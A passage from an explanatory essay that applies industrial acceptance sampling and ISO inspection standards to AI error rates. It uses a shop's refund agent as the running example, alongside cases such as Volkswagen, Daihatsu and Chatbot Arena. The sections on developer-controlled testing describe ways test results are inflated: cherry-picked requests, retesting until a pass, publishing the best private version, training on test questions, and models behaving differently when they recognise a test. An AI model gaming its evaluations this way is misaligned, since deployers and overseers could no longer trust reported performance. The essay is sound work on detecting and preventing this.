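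The Metropolitan Police later used a stricter threshold of 0.64. In the year to September 2025, it reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces, or about 0.0003 percent. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. There were roughly 2,000 alerts in total, so about one alert in 200 was false. Nobody knows how many wanted people the system missed on the street, because measuring that requires a test with volunteers.

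The Guardian reported in December 2025 that British police chiefs had raised the threshold for searches of the national police database after a test found racial bias. At one setting, the false positive rate was 0.04 percent for white people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. The higher threshold reduced the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 percent to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the change about a month later.

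The police forces that wanted more leads had a say in that decision, but the people who might be wrongly matched did not. An importer who accepts a high AQL usually pays for at least some of the bad kettles. A missed suspect is a loss for the police, but a false match mainly harms the person they stop.

A deployer who doesn't choose a threshold gets the developer's default. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's face recognition service to compare the 535 members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photos, and got 28 false matches. The ACLU had kept the default threshold of 80 percent. Amazon replied that it recommended 99 percent for law enforcement. An importer who uses the AQL table's default plan without looking at its OC curve is in much the same position as a deployer who keeps the default threshold.

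An error in face recognition, such as a false alert, is a mistake about one person, whereas the producer's and consumer's risks concern the decision on an entire lot. A police force that had chosen its threshold would still need a sampling plan to check whether the system met its stated error rates.

The shop could use a threshold too, if its agent could reliably estimate the chance that each decision was wrong. It would then send a person every decision with an estimated chance of error above 7.5 percent, the break-even rate from Deming's rule. The shop could adjust that threshold whenever its costs changed, without renegotiating the contract.

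### Compared with the kettle contract

The next table sets the parts of the kettle order's AQL clause beside these arrangements.

| Part of the clause | Kettle order | Standard AI terms | EU rules for high-risk AI | London police cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined failure | Dead element, scratch and so on | Server error or slow response | The developer chooses the metric | False alert or missed face |
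| Stated rate | AQL 2.5 or 4.0 | Up to 99.9% uptime, nothing on accuracy | The developer declares it | Measured at each threshold |
| Risks to both sides | Follow from the sampling plan | None stated | None stated | No limit for either side |
| Sampling method | Random cartons from the whole order | None for accuracy | Left to the developer | Volunteers in a real crowd |
| Who tests | The importer's inspector | The customer | Usually the developer | A public laboratory |
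| Remedy | The importer refuses the order | Credit for downtime and sometimes for slow responses, nothing for wrong answers | Regulators can act | The police change the threshold |

The test in the last column is the closest to the one in the kettle order. An outside body took the measurements under realistic conditions, and the police could see both kinds of error before they chose a setting. But the sale did not depend on the result, which only informed the operator. The standard AI terms have a working remedy, but it covers missing answers rather than wrong ones, which usually do a shop more harm.

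### Why developers don't promise a rate

Developers have good reasons to avoid a general promise about errors. Unlike a kettle, which has one use, the same AI model may write poems, review contracts and decide refunds, so no single requirement fits it. Developers also don't control the prompts or settings. A shop can write confusing instructions, give the model an outdated policy or choose a cheaper setting, and then blame the developer for the mistakes.

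Price is another obstacle. The refund decision above cost about 9 cents, but at a 2.5 percent failure rate and $40 per mistake, the expected loss is $1.00 per decision. A developer that compensated the shop in full would have to charge about twelve times as much. This difference may explain why Anthropic's terms describe the limits on liability as "an essential basis of the bargain".

Deployers can answer that they need a much narrower promise, for one task, one mix of requests and one version of the model. OpenAI's Scale Tier already sells customers reserved capacity on "one specific model snapshot". Google's uptime agreement offers a precedent for handling bad prompts, since it counts only valid requests that conform to its documentation. A failure-rate clause could likewise exclude requests where the shop's policy was missing or contradictory.

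The compensation could be limited as well. Suppose the developer gave a 10 percent credit, or $880, in any month when more than 18 of 500 random decisions were wrong. This would cost the developer an average of about $44 a month if the agent's error rate were 2.5 percent, and about $800 if it were 5 percent. The developer could easily afford $800, but the shop would be losing $200,000 a month to the agent's mistakes, so the credit would do little to protect the shop or make the developer improve the agent. It would mainly be useful as an agreed measurement for deciding when the shop should stop using the agent.

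A company that sells a finished refund agent could promise more than the developer of the underlying model, because it charges more and knows the task. If it charged 99 cents per decision and paid the model's developer 9 cents, it would have 90 cents left. That would cover $40 for each mistake up to a failure rate of about 2.3 percent, before other costs. At a 1 percent failure rate, it would keep 50 cents per decision. A company confident in its failure rate could offer full compensation as a selling point.

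The seller would need to test the agent on requests like the shop's own to be that confident, and the shop may be unwilling to hand over its customers' messages. Without those messages, the seller has to set its price from test cases it picked or wrote itself.

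## What breaks when the developer controls the sampling

The chances of passing given for the kettle order hold only if the inspector draws the sample at random. If 5 percent of the kettles are bad, each kettle drawn at random has a 5 percent chance of being bad, wherever the factory has stacked the bad ones. If the factory picks the 200 kettles itself, nobody can calculate how likely a bad order is to pass. A deployer has the same problem when an AI developer picks the test cases.

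### What random sampling requires

The agreed numbers don't prevent this, because the sampling plan doesn't include the rules for drawing the sample. ISO gives those rules in a separate clause of its 1999 edition. Its 2020 standard for checking a supplier's declared defect rate requires simple random sampling, in which every possible sample is equally likely, or another random method such as stratified sampling, the proportional draw that the inspector can use for kettles in two halls. If a contract states an AQL, a sample size and an acceptance number but omits these rules, the seller can comply with a hand-picked sample.

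The tester has to know each item's chance of selection, but those chances can differ. A tester who draws disputed refund requests five times as often as routine ones can give each disputed result a fifth of the weight of a routine one. Berrada and colleagues corrected their active testing this way.

Weighting the test results cannot correct for requests that had no chance of being sampled. Suppose disputed requests make up 20 percent of a shop's traffic and the test contains none. The agent's failure rate on disputed requests could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. If it fails on 1 percent of the other requests, its overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0.8 to 20.8 percent, however many of those other requests the developer tests.

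### How sellers of goods have influenced tests

The simplest way to influence an inspection is to choose the pieces. In *Sampling Is an Important Part of a Random Inspection*, Anjoran, whose company inspects goods in China, describes inspectors who ask factory staff for the required number of pieces. The factory can then select its best products and even touch them up. Anjoran says such an inspector could miss a fault in 40 percent of the goods and report a pass. A random sample of 200 would contain about 80 pieces with that fault.

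Picking cartons properly often takes 30 to 90 minutes, because the inspector has to get them from the middle and bottom of each pile and then stay with them so that nobody replaces the contents. Factories often refuse the extra work, and inspectors don't want to start the day with an argument. Anjoran is sure that some factories hide defective pieces at the bottom, though he cites no particular case. He also says that staff naturally take cartons from the top because it is easier, so a sample can be unrepresentative even when nobody intends to deceive.

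An inspector paid by the seller may distort the result rather than the sample. In the 1970s, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found serious weaknesses in the inspection of American grain. *Assessment Of The National Grain Inspection System* recommended that federal staff take over the sampling, grading and weighing. A later GAO report describes inspectors illegally adjusting results near the line between two grades, generally in favour of the company that had requested and paid for the inspection.

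Small adjustments of this kind can have a large effect. In the kettle example, an order with 5 percent defects has a 58 percent chance of passing. If the inspector overlooks up to two defective kettles in the sample of 200, that chance rises to 80 percent.

Sellers have also prepared special samples. In April 2023, Daihatsu (2023), a carmaker owned by Toyota, admitted it had modified the lining of the front doors for side-collision tests. The affected models on sale totalled 88,123 cars. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the modification was a notch that made the door less likely to break with a sharp edge when the airbag went off. The cars customers bought lacked the notch. The company learned of the modification from a whistleblower.

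That December, an outside investigation found irregularities in 174 more items. According to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023), they included airbag tests that used a different control unit from the one in mass-produced cars. Toyota has also listed tests of its own models that used parts different from those in production cars, such as a rear door lining.

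Daihatsu said that when it repeated the tests with the proper door lining, the cars met the rules. Toyota said the same of nearly all the later cases, although one model might not meet the legal standard for unlocking its doors after a side collision. So the special parts mostly did not hide unsafe cars, but the original tests could not have shown that because they were done on a different product.

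Volkswagen's emissions fraud would have worked even if regulators had picked the cars at random. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes software that detected the official laboratory test from its published driving pattern. The cars used their full emission controls during the test but reduced them on the road, where they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports about 590,000 affected cars in the US.

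Researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road and published the discrepancy with laboratory results in 2014. Regulators then questioned Volkswagen for more than 18 months while its staff blamed innocent technical problems. Every affected car had software that detected the laboratory test, so testing more cars in the same laboratory would only have produced more passes. The test conditions have to represent normal use, just as the sampled items have to represent the batch. AI models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

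### A test made of easy requests

Suppose 80 percent of the shop's refund requests are routine and 20 percent are disputed, for example because the customer says that a parcel never arrived and the courier says that it did. The agent decides 1 percent of the routine requests and 25 percent of the disputed ones wrongly. Its true failure rate is:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 25% = 5.8%

That is 5,800 wrong decisions a month. At $40 each, they cost the shop $232,000, which is more than the $200,000 the agent saves in staff time.

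The next table shows how often this agent would pass if the developer drew the test from different mixes of the two kinds. It covers the ordinary plan from the kettle order and the stricter one the shop and developer negotiated.

| Disputed requests in the test's mix | Failure rate on that mix | Chance of passing, 200 tested and 10 allowed | Chance of passing, 500 tested and 18 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
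| 20%, as in the shop | 5.8% | 39% | 2% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 92% | 66% |
| 5% | 2.2% | over 99% | 98% |
| None | 1.0% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The stricter plan works well on the shop's real mix of requests, rejecting the agent 98 percent of the time. But if the developer halves the share of disputed requests in the sample, the agent passes two times in three. This modest change in the mix affects the result more than the choice between allowing 18 failures and allowing 21, which the parties may have spent weeks negotiating.

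A larger sample would not help. If the developer tested 10,000 routine requests, it could report a failure rate of 1 percent with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.8 to 1.2 percent. The interval accounts for random sampling error but not for the requests left out of the sample, so it would give the shop false confidence in a figure that is almost six times too low.

Changing the test also takes much less work than improving the agent. To lower the true failure rate to 2.2 percent, the developer would have to cut the failure rate on disputed requests from 25 percent to 7 percent. It can get the same test result by reducing those requests from 20 percent of the test sample to 5 percent.

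### Testing until the agent passes

A developer can draw every sample at random and still mislead the shop by repeating the test until the agent passes. If a bad lot has a chance P of passing one test, its chance of passing at least one of k independent tests is:

1 − (1 − P)^k

The usual consumer's risk is 10 percent, meaning that a product bad enough to reject has a 10 percent chance of passing one test. Five independent tests raise the chance of at least one pass to 41 percent, and a seller that keeps testing until the product passes needs ten tests on average. If the seller then shows the buyer only the passing result, the report is accurate about that test, but the buyer's risk is no longer 10 percent.

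ISO's standard for isolated lots does not let a factory resubmit a refused lot unchanged in the hope of a luckier sample. *Sampling Inspection Procedures* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 1995), which reproduces the standard's 1985 edition, allows a supplier to resubmit the lot only if the responsible authority agrees and the supplier has first checked every unit and replaced or corrected the bad ones.

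The drug industry calls retesting a product until it passes "testing into compliance". *FDA Warning Letter*, an article on a drug manufacturing website, describes a company that investigated possible contamination in 22 lots. After the samples failed, it changed its method of analysis and tested new samples. Those failed too, so it switched to another method that it had not validated, got passing results and released the lots. According to RAPS, a society for drug regulation professionals, the FDA also warned the skin-product maker Spa De Soleil for resampling and retesting products for microbes in an attempt to get a pass. The company had not properly investigated 51 out-of-limit results between May 2024 and July 2025.

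Software tests are easier to repeat than factory inspections. A second inspection costs money and leaves a record with the importer, whereas a developer can repeat a 500-request test of an agent overnight without telling the shop about the first run. If the agent has a true failure rate of 5 percent, its chance of passing the stricter plan at least once rises from about 9 percent with one run to 36 percent with five.

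This calculation assumes that each run uses new requests. If the developer reuses the same 500, the results vary less, because the agent will get many of the same requests wrong each time. But the developer can now see which ones it gets wrong. Suppose the agent fails on 29 of the 500, and the developer adds instructions that correct those 29 decisions. The next run could show no failures, but if the instructions don't help with other requests, the agent's failure rate in the shop will still be close to 5.8 percent.

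A developer may have a legitimate reason to repeat a run, such as a crash in the grading software or last year's refund policy being loaded by mistake. Those faults justify discarding a run whatever its result. If the developer looks for them only after a run fails, it will discard failed runs more often than passed ones.

### Keeping the best of many versions

Developers usually build several versions of a model and release the one that scores best. This is good practice, but the winner's test score will overstate how well it performs. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of the refund agent, each with a true failure rate of 5 percent, and tests each on its own random sample of 200 requests. The versions average ten failures each, but the version with the fewest failures averages only 4.7, or 2.4 percent. About four times in ten, its measured failure rate is 2 percent or lower. On 200 new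 requests, it would again fail on about ten.

| Equal versions, all with a true rate of 5% | Average failure rate shown by the best on 200 requests | Chance that at least one passes, 500 tested and 18 allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 9% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 60% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 84% |

The last column also applies to repeated tests of a single version, because testing 20 equally good versions once each is statistically the same as testing one version 20 times. The bias is smaller if the developer tests all the versions on the same requests, because some of the chance error is then the same for every version.

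Versions differ in quality, so the best score partly reflects a better agent. If the true failure rates vary around 5 percent with a standard deviation of one percentage point, about 30 percent of the best version's apparent lead over the average will be real. The best of 20 versions might then show a failure rate of around 2 percent in testing and have a true rate of about 4 percent. The developer has good reason to release that version, but 2 percent is too low a failure rate to promise.

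### Private tests before a public ranking

The best evidence that this happens in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The organisers convert the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers.

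*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study of the Chatbot Arena rankings, found that some developers could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate ranking for models that handle images. Google had ten private versions on the main ranking between January and March 2025. The study found none from academic laboratories.

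To measure the effect of luck, researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models on a leaderboard. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap this size can easily arise by chance. A developer that could see both scores and publish only the higher one would have gained 17 points without improving the model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 38 points apart, with nine models ranked between them.

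Their estimate for larger numbers of versions is less reliable. They simulated the ranking and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage, but only about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The effect is clearly upward, since the highest of several noisy scores is too high on average.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete in the same ranking, which they disclose. The ranking's organisers disputed parts of the paper, replying that their policy of testing unreleased models was public and that a developer's choice to submit more models did not make the ranking unfair to others.

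Unlike in the refund test, visitors to Chatbot Arena wrote the requests, so the developers did not pick easy ones. The scores were still biased because the developers chose which results to publish. A shop that supplied 500 of its own requests would also get a biased score if the developer could try 20 versions on them in private and choose which result to report.

The ranking also produced a case much like Daihatsu's doors. In April 2025, Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had reached second place. Meta mentioned in small print that the ranked version was an experimental one tuned for conversation. It was not the version people could download. The organisers said Meta should have made this clearer. When they added the released version, it came 32nd. Singh and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that a model on the ranking matches the one customers can use.

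### Leaked questions, different settings and selective reporting

Developers train AI models on huge amounts of text, which may include test questions and their answers. A model can then score well because it has already seen the questions. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI checked for this by writing about 1,200 new school maths problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular public test. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Leaked questions therefore don't always inflate a score, but nobody can rule out that they have by looking at the score alone.

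If the refund agent has a true failure rate of 5.8 percent but has learned the right answers to 60 percent of the test cases, it will fail only about 2.3 percent of them. It would then pass the stricter plan about 97 percent of the time instead of 2 percent.

A developer can also train for a test without using its exact questions. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of data from Chatbot Arena. Raising that share from none to 70 percent increased the model's win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on ArenaHard, a test built from the same kind of request. The training did little for other tasks. Training a refund agent on the kind of requests the shop receives would be useful and fair. It would mislead the shop only if the test requests resembled the training data more than the customers' requests do.

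A private test can leak too. Singh and colleagues note that a developer whose model runs on its own servers receives every request that Chatbot Arena sends it. The same would happen if the shop tested the agent through the developer's service. The contract may forbid the developer to train on those requests, but the test is no longer secret from the developer after the first run.

Test settings are another source of error. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths questions. Epoch AI, which built the test, got about 10 percent when it tested the released model in April 2025. It said that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different set of the problems. OpenAI's announcement had also included a lower figure close to Epoch AI's result, which could have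 shown a careful reader that the score depended on the settings, but most people remembered the 25 percent. The shop would face the same problem if the developer tested the refund agent at high effort and the shop ran it at a cheaper setting.

Selective reporting can mislead even when every number is correct. When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, it published a chart of scores on a school maths competition. Grok's bars included results from taking the most common of 64 answers to each question. The chart left out the equivalent score for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which outscored Grok when each model answered only once. An OpenAI employee objected, and an xAI co-founder replied that OpenAI had published similar charts.

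These cases all come from public rankings and product launches, where a high score brings publicity. There seems to be no public case of a developer manipulating a test that a deployer had written into a contract, but such contracts are rare. The incentive to manipulate a contract test would be at least as strong, since failing it would lose the developer a sale.

### Why the developer should still test

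The shop should still consider the developer's tests. The developer can test months before release, while it can still fix what it finds, and it knows which requests caused trouble in earlier versions. A random sample of 200 requests from the shop's traffic would contain about 40 disputed ones, and the agent would get about ten of those wrong. If the developer chose 200 disputed requests, it would find about 50 failures and learn much more about their causes.

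Deliberate selection can even improve the estimate of the overall failure rate, if the developer reports it. Suppose the developer tests 200 routine and 200 disputed requests, each drawn at random from the shop's requests of that kind, and weights the two failure rates by 80 and 20 percent. This estimate is about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 790 requests. The selection changes the mix just as much as hiding the disputed requests would, but anyone who knows the weights can correct for it.

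Developers also have fair reasons to keep test cases private. Published questions can end up in the next model's training data, and some tests contain other customers' messages or requests for dangerous information. Singh and colleagues accept that there are valid reasons for private testing before a release, such as keeping an unreleased model anonymous, but they object to hiding the scores afterwards.

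Cost is another argument for having the developer do the testing. One large test, with a failure rate for each kind of request, could serve 100 shops, as long as the shops knew how the developer had chosen the cases.

### Honest mismatch and deliberate selection

A developer can produce a misleading test by accident. It might take its test cases from shops whose staff handle all disputes, so the data contain only routine requests. The agent from the earlier example would then show a failure rate of 1 percent, just as if the developer had removed the disputed requests on purpose. The deployer faces the same risk either way, but how it should respond depends on the cause.

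| Problem with the test | Honest cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
| Too few hard requests | The test data come from shops with simpler traffic | The developer removes kinds of request on which the agent fails |
| Several runs, one report | A software fault spoiled the first run | The developer repeats the test until the agent passes |
| Known questions | Public test cases slipped into the training data | The developer trains the agent on the test |
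| Different settings | The shop later chose a cheaper setting | The developer tests a version that it doesn't sell |

If the developer's tests unintentionally differ from the shop's requests, the solution is usually simple. The shop tells the developer that a fifth of its requests are disputed, and the developer tests more of those or admits that it has no data on them. A developer that selected the cases to hide its failure rate has a reason to resist, because the correction would reveal that rate. The developer's response is therefore some evidence of whether the mismatch was deliberate.

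Suppose the developer tests the agent on 500 random requests and finds 29 failures. It reviews them, decides that the refund policy was ambiguous in 12, and drops those 12 from the test. That leaves 17 failures in 488 requests, within the limit of 18. Each exclusion may be reasonable, since real policies do have gaps. But the developer did not review the agent's 471 passing decisions, some of which may have been wrong, so it corrected only the mistakes that counted against it, perhaps without noticing.

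A developer can avoid selecting for good results by choosing what to test and report before it sees them. It can exclude all requests with attachments because its test software can't read them, and the shop can allow for that gap if the developer reports it. But if the developer excludes requests because the agent failed on them, the reported failure rate will be too low, even if the developer had a plausible reason for each exclusion. The same applies to choosing which runs, versions and settings to report. Grading errors and near-identical cases can also distort a test, but that can happen even with a random sample.

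A developer could report where the cases came from, what it excluded and when, how many versions and runs it tried, and which settings it used. The shop could then correct most honest mismatches. But a dishonest developer could leave out the first four runs, and the shop could not detect the omission from the remaining figures.

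## How a deployer or an outside tester can check the developer's figure

A shop that doubts the developer's failure rate can test the agent on its own requests or hire someone else to do it. The shop is checking whether a published number is true, which is a different task from an importer's decision whether to accept an order of 5,000 kettles. ISO has a separate standard for checking such numbers and warns testers against using AQL plans for that purpose.

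### Why an AQL plan is the wrong tool

ISO 2859-4, the 2020 standard on declared quality levels, explains that AQL plans are for agreements between two parties. They are pragmatic rules for deciding whether to release goods, and they do not refer to any rate the supplier has declared. Auditors should therefore not use them to verify a declared rate.

A product can fail an AQL test even when it meets the agreed limit. For example, the plans for an AQL of 1.5 percent reject between 1 and 18 percent of lots with exactly that defect rate. Two parties who have agreed on a plan can accept its risk. But a tester who publicly calls a developer's claim false needs to know how often the test would fail a developer whose claim was true, and under an AQL plan that depends mostly on the size of the lot.

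FAO adds that acceptance sampling always ends in acceptance or rejection, whereas a test of conformity can be inconclusive. It cites a paper by Holst, Thyregod and Wilrich, who argue that a declaration of conformity should hold beyond reasonable doubt. FAO considers the relation between the two kinds of test unsettled because ISO's own documents conflict on this.

### Testing a claim of 0.65 percent

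Suppose the developer declares that its refund agent decides 0.65 percent of requests wrongly. To use ISO's table, the shop needs that rate and one of four levels, from 0 to III, which determine how well the test can tell a true claim from a false one. At level II, the shop tests 127 decisions and treats the claim as contradicted only if three or more are wrong. ISO gives a similar example, in which 127 records of administrative transactions are sampled from five business days, with 25 or 26 chosen at random from each day. The shop could sample last week's requests in the same way.

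A correct claim has only about a 5 percent chance of being contradicted under this plan. The price is that the test can miss a large error. ISO measures this with the limiting quality ratio, which is how many times worse than the claim the true rate has to be before the test misses it at most 10 percent of the time. Here the ratio is 6.45, and 6.45 × 0.65 percent is about 4.2 percent. By the binomial formula, the claim survives this often:

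| True failure rate | Wrong decisions a month | Chance that the claim of 0.65% survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65% | 650 | 95% |
| 1.3% | 1,300 | 77% |
| 2% | 2,000 | 53% |
| 2.5% | 2,500 | 38% |
| 4.2% | 4,200 | 9% |

So an agent that makes three times as many mistakes as the developer claims is more likely than not to pass. ISO tells testers to report a failed test as strong evidence against the claim, but a passed one as meaning only that they found no such evidence in a limited sample.

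The other levels involve the same trade-off:

| Level | Decisions tested | Failures allowed | Chance of contradicting a correct claim | True rate that survives one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 0 | 18% | about 7% |
| I | 52 | 1 | 5% | about 7% |
| II | 127 | 2 | 5% | about 4% |
| III | 202 | 3 | 4% | about 3% |

All four plans favor the developer when the evidence is unclear. A shop that wants positive evidence can instead require 460 decisions without a failure, a test that an agent with a failure rate of exactly 0.65 percent would pass only one time in 20. A fairer test would distinguish a rate of 0.65 percent from one of 1.3 percent, with the usual 5 percent risk of rejecting an agent at the lower rate and 10 percent risk of accepting one at the higher rate. This takes about 1,900 decisions, with 18 failures allowed. At $3 a review, it costs about $5,700, compared with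 $381 for the test of 127 decisions.

ISO forbids the procedure when the declared rate is an estimate from a sample of the same population, because the tester then has to allow for the error in that estimate too. Published failure rates for AI models are usually such estimates. If the developer found 13 failures in 2,000 requests, its best estimate is 0.65 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.35 to 1.1 percent. An honest developer that declared 0.65 percent could be contradicted simply because its own test happened to find unusually few failures. It would be safer for the developer to declare 1.1 percent, a rate it has good reason to think it can meet, and to publish both counts as well. The shop could then compare its own sample directly with the developer's.

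### When two honest tests disagree

Like the factory and the importer, the developer and the shop may each run a fair test and get opposite results. If a system has probability P of passing a plan, the chance that it passes once and then fails on the same plan is P × (1 − P). This chance is highest, at 25 percent, when P = 0.5. For the plan of 500 decisions with 18 failures allowed, P is 0.5 when the true failure rate is about 3.7 percent.

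ISO's *Acceptance sampling procedures based on the allocation of priorities principle (APP)* (ISO 28598-1, 2017) offers a way to reduce such disputes. It lets the supplier, the customer and a third party each choose a sampling plan that suits their own resources. They have to agree only on a quality limit and on the risks that one party's test may impose on another. The supplier's test must be unlikely to pass a lot that is worse than the limit, and the customer's test must be unlikely to fail a lot that meets it.

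This limits how often the two tests contradict each other, because the supplier's test rarely passes a lot that is worse than the limit and the customer's test rarely fails a lot that meets it. If the risk of each error is 10 percent, a lot will pass the supplier's test and then fail the customer's at most 10 percent of the time, whatever its true defect rate.

Suppose the shop and the developer set the limit at 3 percent. The developer could test 1,000 requests and allow 22 failures, while the shop tests 200 and allows nine. The developer's test would then have at most about an 8 percent chance of passing a system that exceeds the limit, and the shop's test would have at most about an 8 percent chance of failing a system that meets it. If the two samples are independent and come from the same mix of requests, the chance that the developer's test passes and the shop's test fails is at most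 about 1 percent, whatever the true failure rate.

Avoiding disputes this way is demanding for the developer, whose agent needs a true failure rate of about 1.6 percent to pass the developer's own test 95 percent of the time. The shop also takes a risk, because its test of 200 would pass an agent with a 7 percent failure rate about one time in ten. It therefore relies on the developer's test to catch most bad agents, which works only if the developer sampled honestly.

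ISO lets the customer express its confidence in the supplier as a "trust level", based on earlier inspections, certificates or its own judgement, and test less as trust grows. If the customer has reason to distrust the supplier, ISO refers it to plans based on limiting quality, which normally need large samples. A shop that has never worked with a developer, and cannot see how the developer chose its test cases, should start with those plans.

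### Who pays the tester

Hiring an outside tester helps only if the tester has no reason to please the developer. The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit since 1996. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 plants that the rules required to hire and pay their own private auditors. They tested a different arrangement on about half of these plants, chosen at random.

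For two years, they assigned an auditor to each of these plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. They also sent engineers from independent colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

The engineers also visited some plants that had kept the old system, and found it largely corrupt. Auditors had reported only 7 percent of those plants as over the limit for suspended particles in the air, but the engineers found 59 percent over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it, compared with 19 percent of the engineers'. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the usual cost of taking and analysing all the samples, so some auditors were presumably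 making up numbers.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from recruiting more honest auditors. The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties from the regulator.

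Under the old system, auditors needed a certificate, could lose it for a false report, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. These safeguards achieved little while nobody repeated the measurements. Duflo and colleagues introduced their changes together, so they cannot tell which mattered most. The changes did not end false reporting. For suspended particles, 39 percent of the auditors' readings under the new system still fell just under the limit, compared with 14 percent of the engineers' readings.

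Who pays the auditor seems to matter less in some other kinds of audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers in 66 countries, all by one large auditing firm. Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit. They reported 8 percent fewer when the factory or its agent paid instead of the buyer, and 4 percent fewer when the team included someone who had audited the same factory before. Teams with more training in auditing reported more violations.

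The study compares audits of the same supplier, which rules out many other explanations, but nobody assigned the payer at random. Nobody repeated the audits either, so Short and colleagues cannot show whether buyer-paid audits were more accurate or only stricter. The effect may also be smaller than in Gujarat, because a global auditing firm has a reputation to lose, whereas an auditor in Gujarat could win business by being lenient.

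For the refund agent, the cheapest practice to copy is repeating the measurement. If a tester grades 500 decisions, a second reviewer can regrade a random 100 for $300. The tester's fee should be the same whether the agent passes or fails, and someone other than the developer should choose the tester. The shop isn't neutral either, since it may want failures it can use to negotiate the price. A regrade by someone with no stake in the sale would catch bias in either direction.

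### What counts as an independent inspector

ISO/IEC 17020 is the international standard for inspection companies. Its third edition (ISO, 2026) reduced the categories of independence from three to two, Type A and Type non-A. UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, gives the publication date as 27 March 2026 and describes a three-year period for inspection bodies to move to the new text (*ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*).

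Type A is the stricter category. European Accreditation (2024), which represents national accreditation bodies, quotes the 2012 edition's rule that staff of a Type A body may not take part in the design, manufacture, supply, installation, purchase, ownership, use or maintenance of the items they inspect. This excludes the buyer's staff as well as the seller's, so a test by the shop's own employees would not be a Type A inspection, and neither would a test by the developer.

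A company that inspects its own products can be a Type non-A body, but it has to be impartial. CEN's *Conformity assessment* (2026), which includes a 2025 draft of the standard, explains that Type A and Type non-A bodies differ in independence but have the same duty to be impartial.

*ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), by NATA, Australia's accreditation body, sets out the requirements of the new edition. An inspection body must keep looking for threats to its impartiality, including those from its staff's relationships, and may not pay inspectors in a way that influences their results. It must keep clients' information confidential under legally enforceable commitments. It must also assess what its mistakes could cost and hold enough insurance or reserves to cover them. If it uses AI in its inspections, it must ensure the AI is suitable for the job. This would apply to a tester that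 uses another model to grade refund decisions.

These rules would improve most tests of AI models, but they allow the seller to be the client, because the standard defines the client as whoever requests the inspection. A pollution auditor in Gujarat might have had no part in building or running a plant and still have depended on its owner for next year's fee. A contract between the shop and the developer should therefore require a Type A body and also say who selects the tester and who pays.

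### A sealed test from the shop's own requests

The shop has an advantage over anyone who builds a public benchmark, because it receives 100,000 new requests a month. It can draw 500 at random from last month's requests and have reviewers decide the right outcome for each under the refund policy. It can then run the agent once, with the version and settings it will use in practice. The reviewers should not see the agent's answers before they decide, since a persuasive explanation could sway them.

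Each side may worry that the other will change something afterwards, so before the run the shop can send the developer a digital fingerprint of the test file, and the developer can commit to one version of the agent. The fingerprint is a short code that reveals nothing useful about the file's contents but would change if anyone altered a single case. If the two sides later disagree about the result, the shop can show the file to an outside expert, who recalculates the code to check that the shop didn't replace or drop any cases.

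Last month's requests may still differ from next month's. Running the agent alongside the staff for a few weeks, without sending its decisions to customers, gives a closer match. This can also make reviewing cheaper, because the staff decide every request anyway. Suppose the agent handles 2,000 random requests and disagrees with the staff on 100 of them. Reviewing those 100 costs $300. Reviewing a random 200 of the other 1,900, in case the staff and the agent made the same mistake, adds $600. Reviewing all 2,000 would cost $6,000.

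Keeping the test requests secret is harder, because a developer that hosts the agent will see them. The shop should therefore use new ones next time. The requests also contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. An outside tester bound by ISO/IEC 17020's confidentiality rules could hold the file and report only the counts, but the agent would still have to process the messages. The shop can replace the names and addresses with invented ones, as long as that doesn't change the right decision.

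The tester also needs access to the agent that customers get. It should use an ordinary customer account where possible, so that the developer can't tell which requests are tests. In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance, which gave plants a chance to run cleaner on the day. If an outside tester needs more than the ordinary service, such as the agent's instructions or its record of earlier versions, the developer has to agree, and the shop should get that agreement before it signs the contract.

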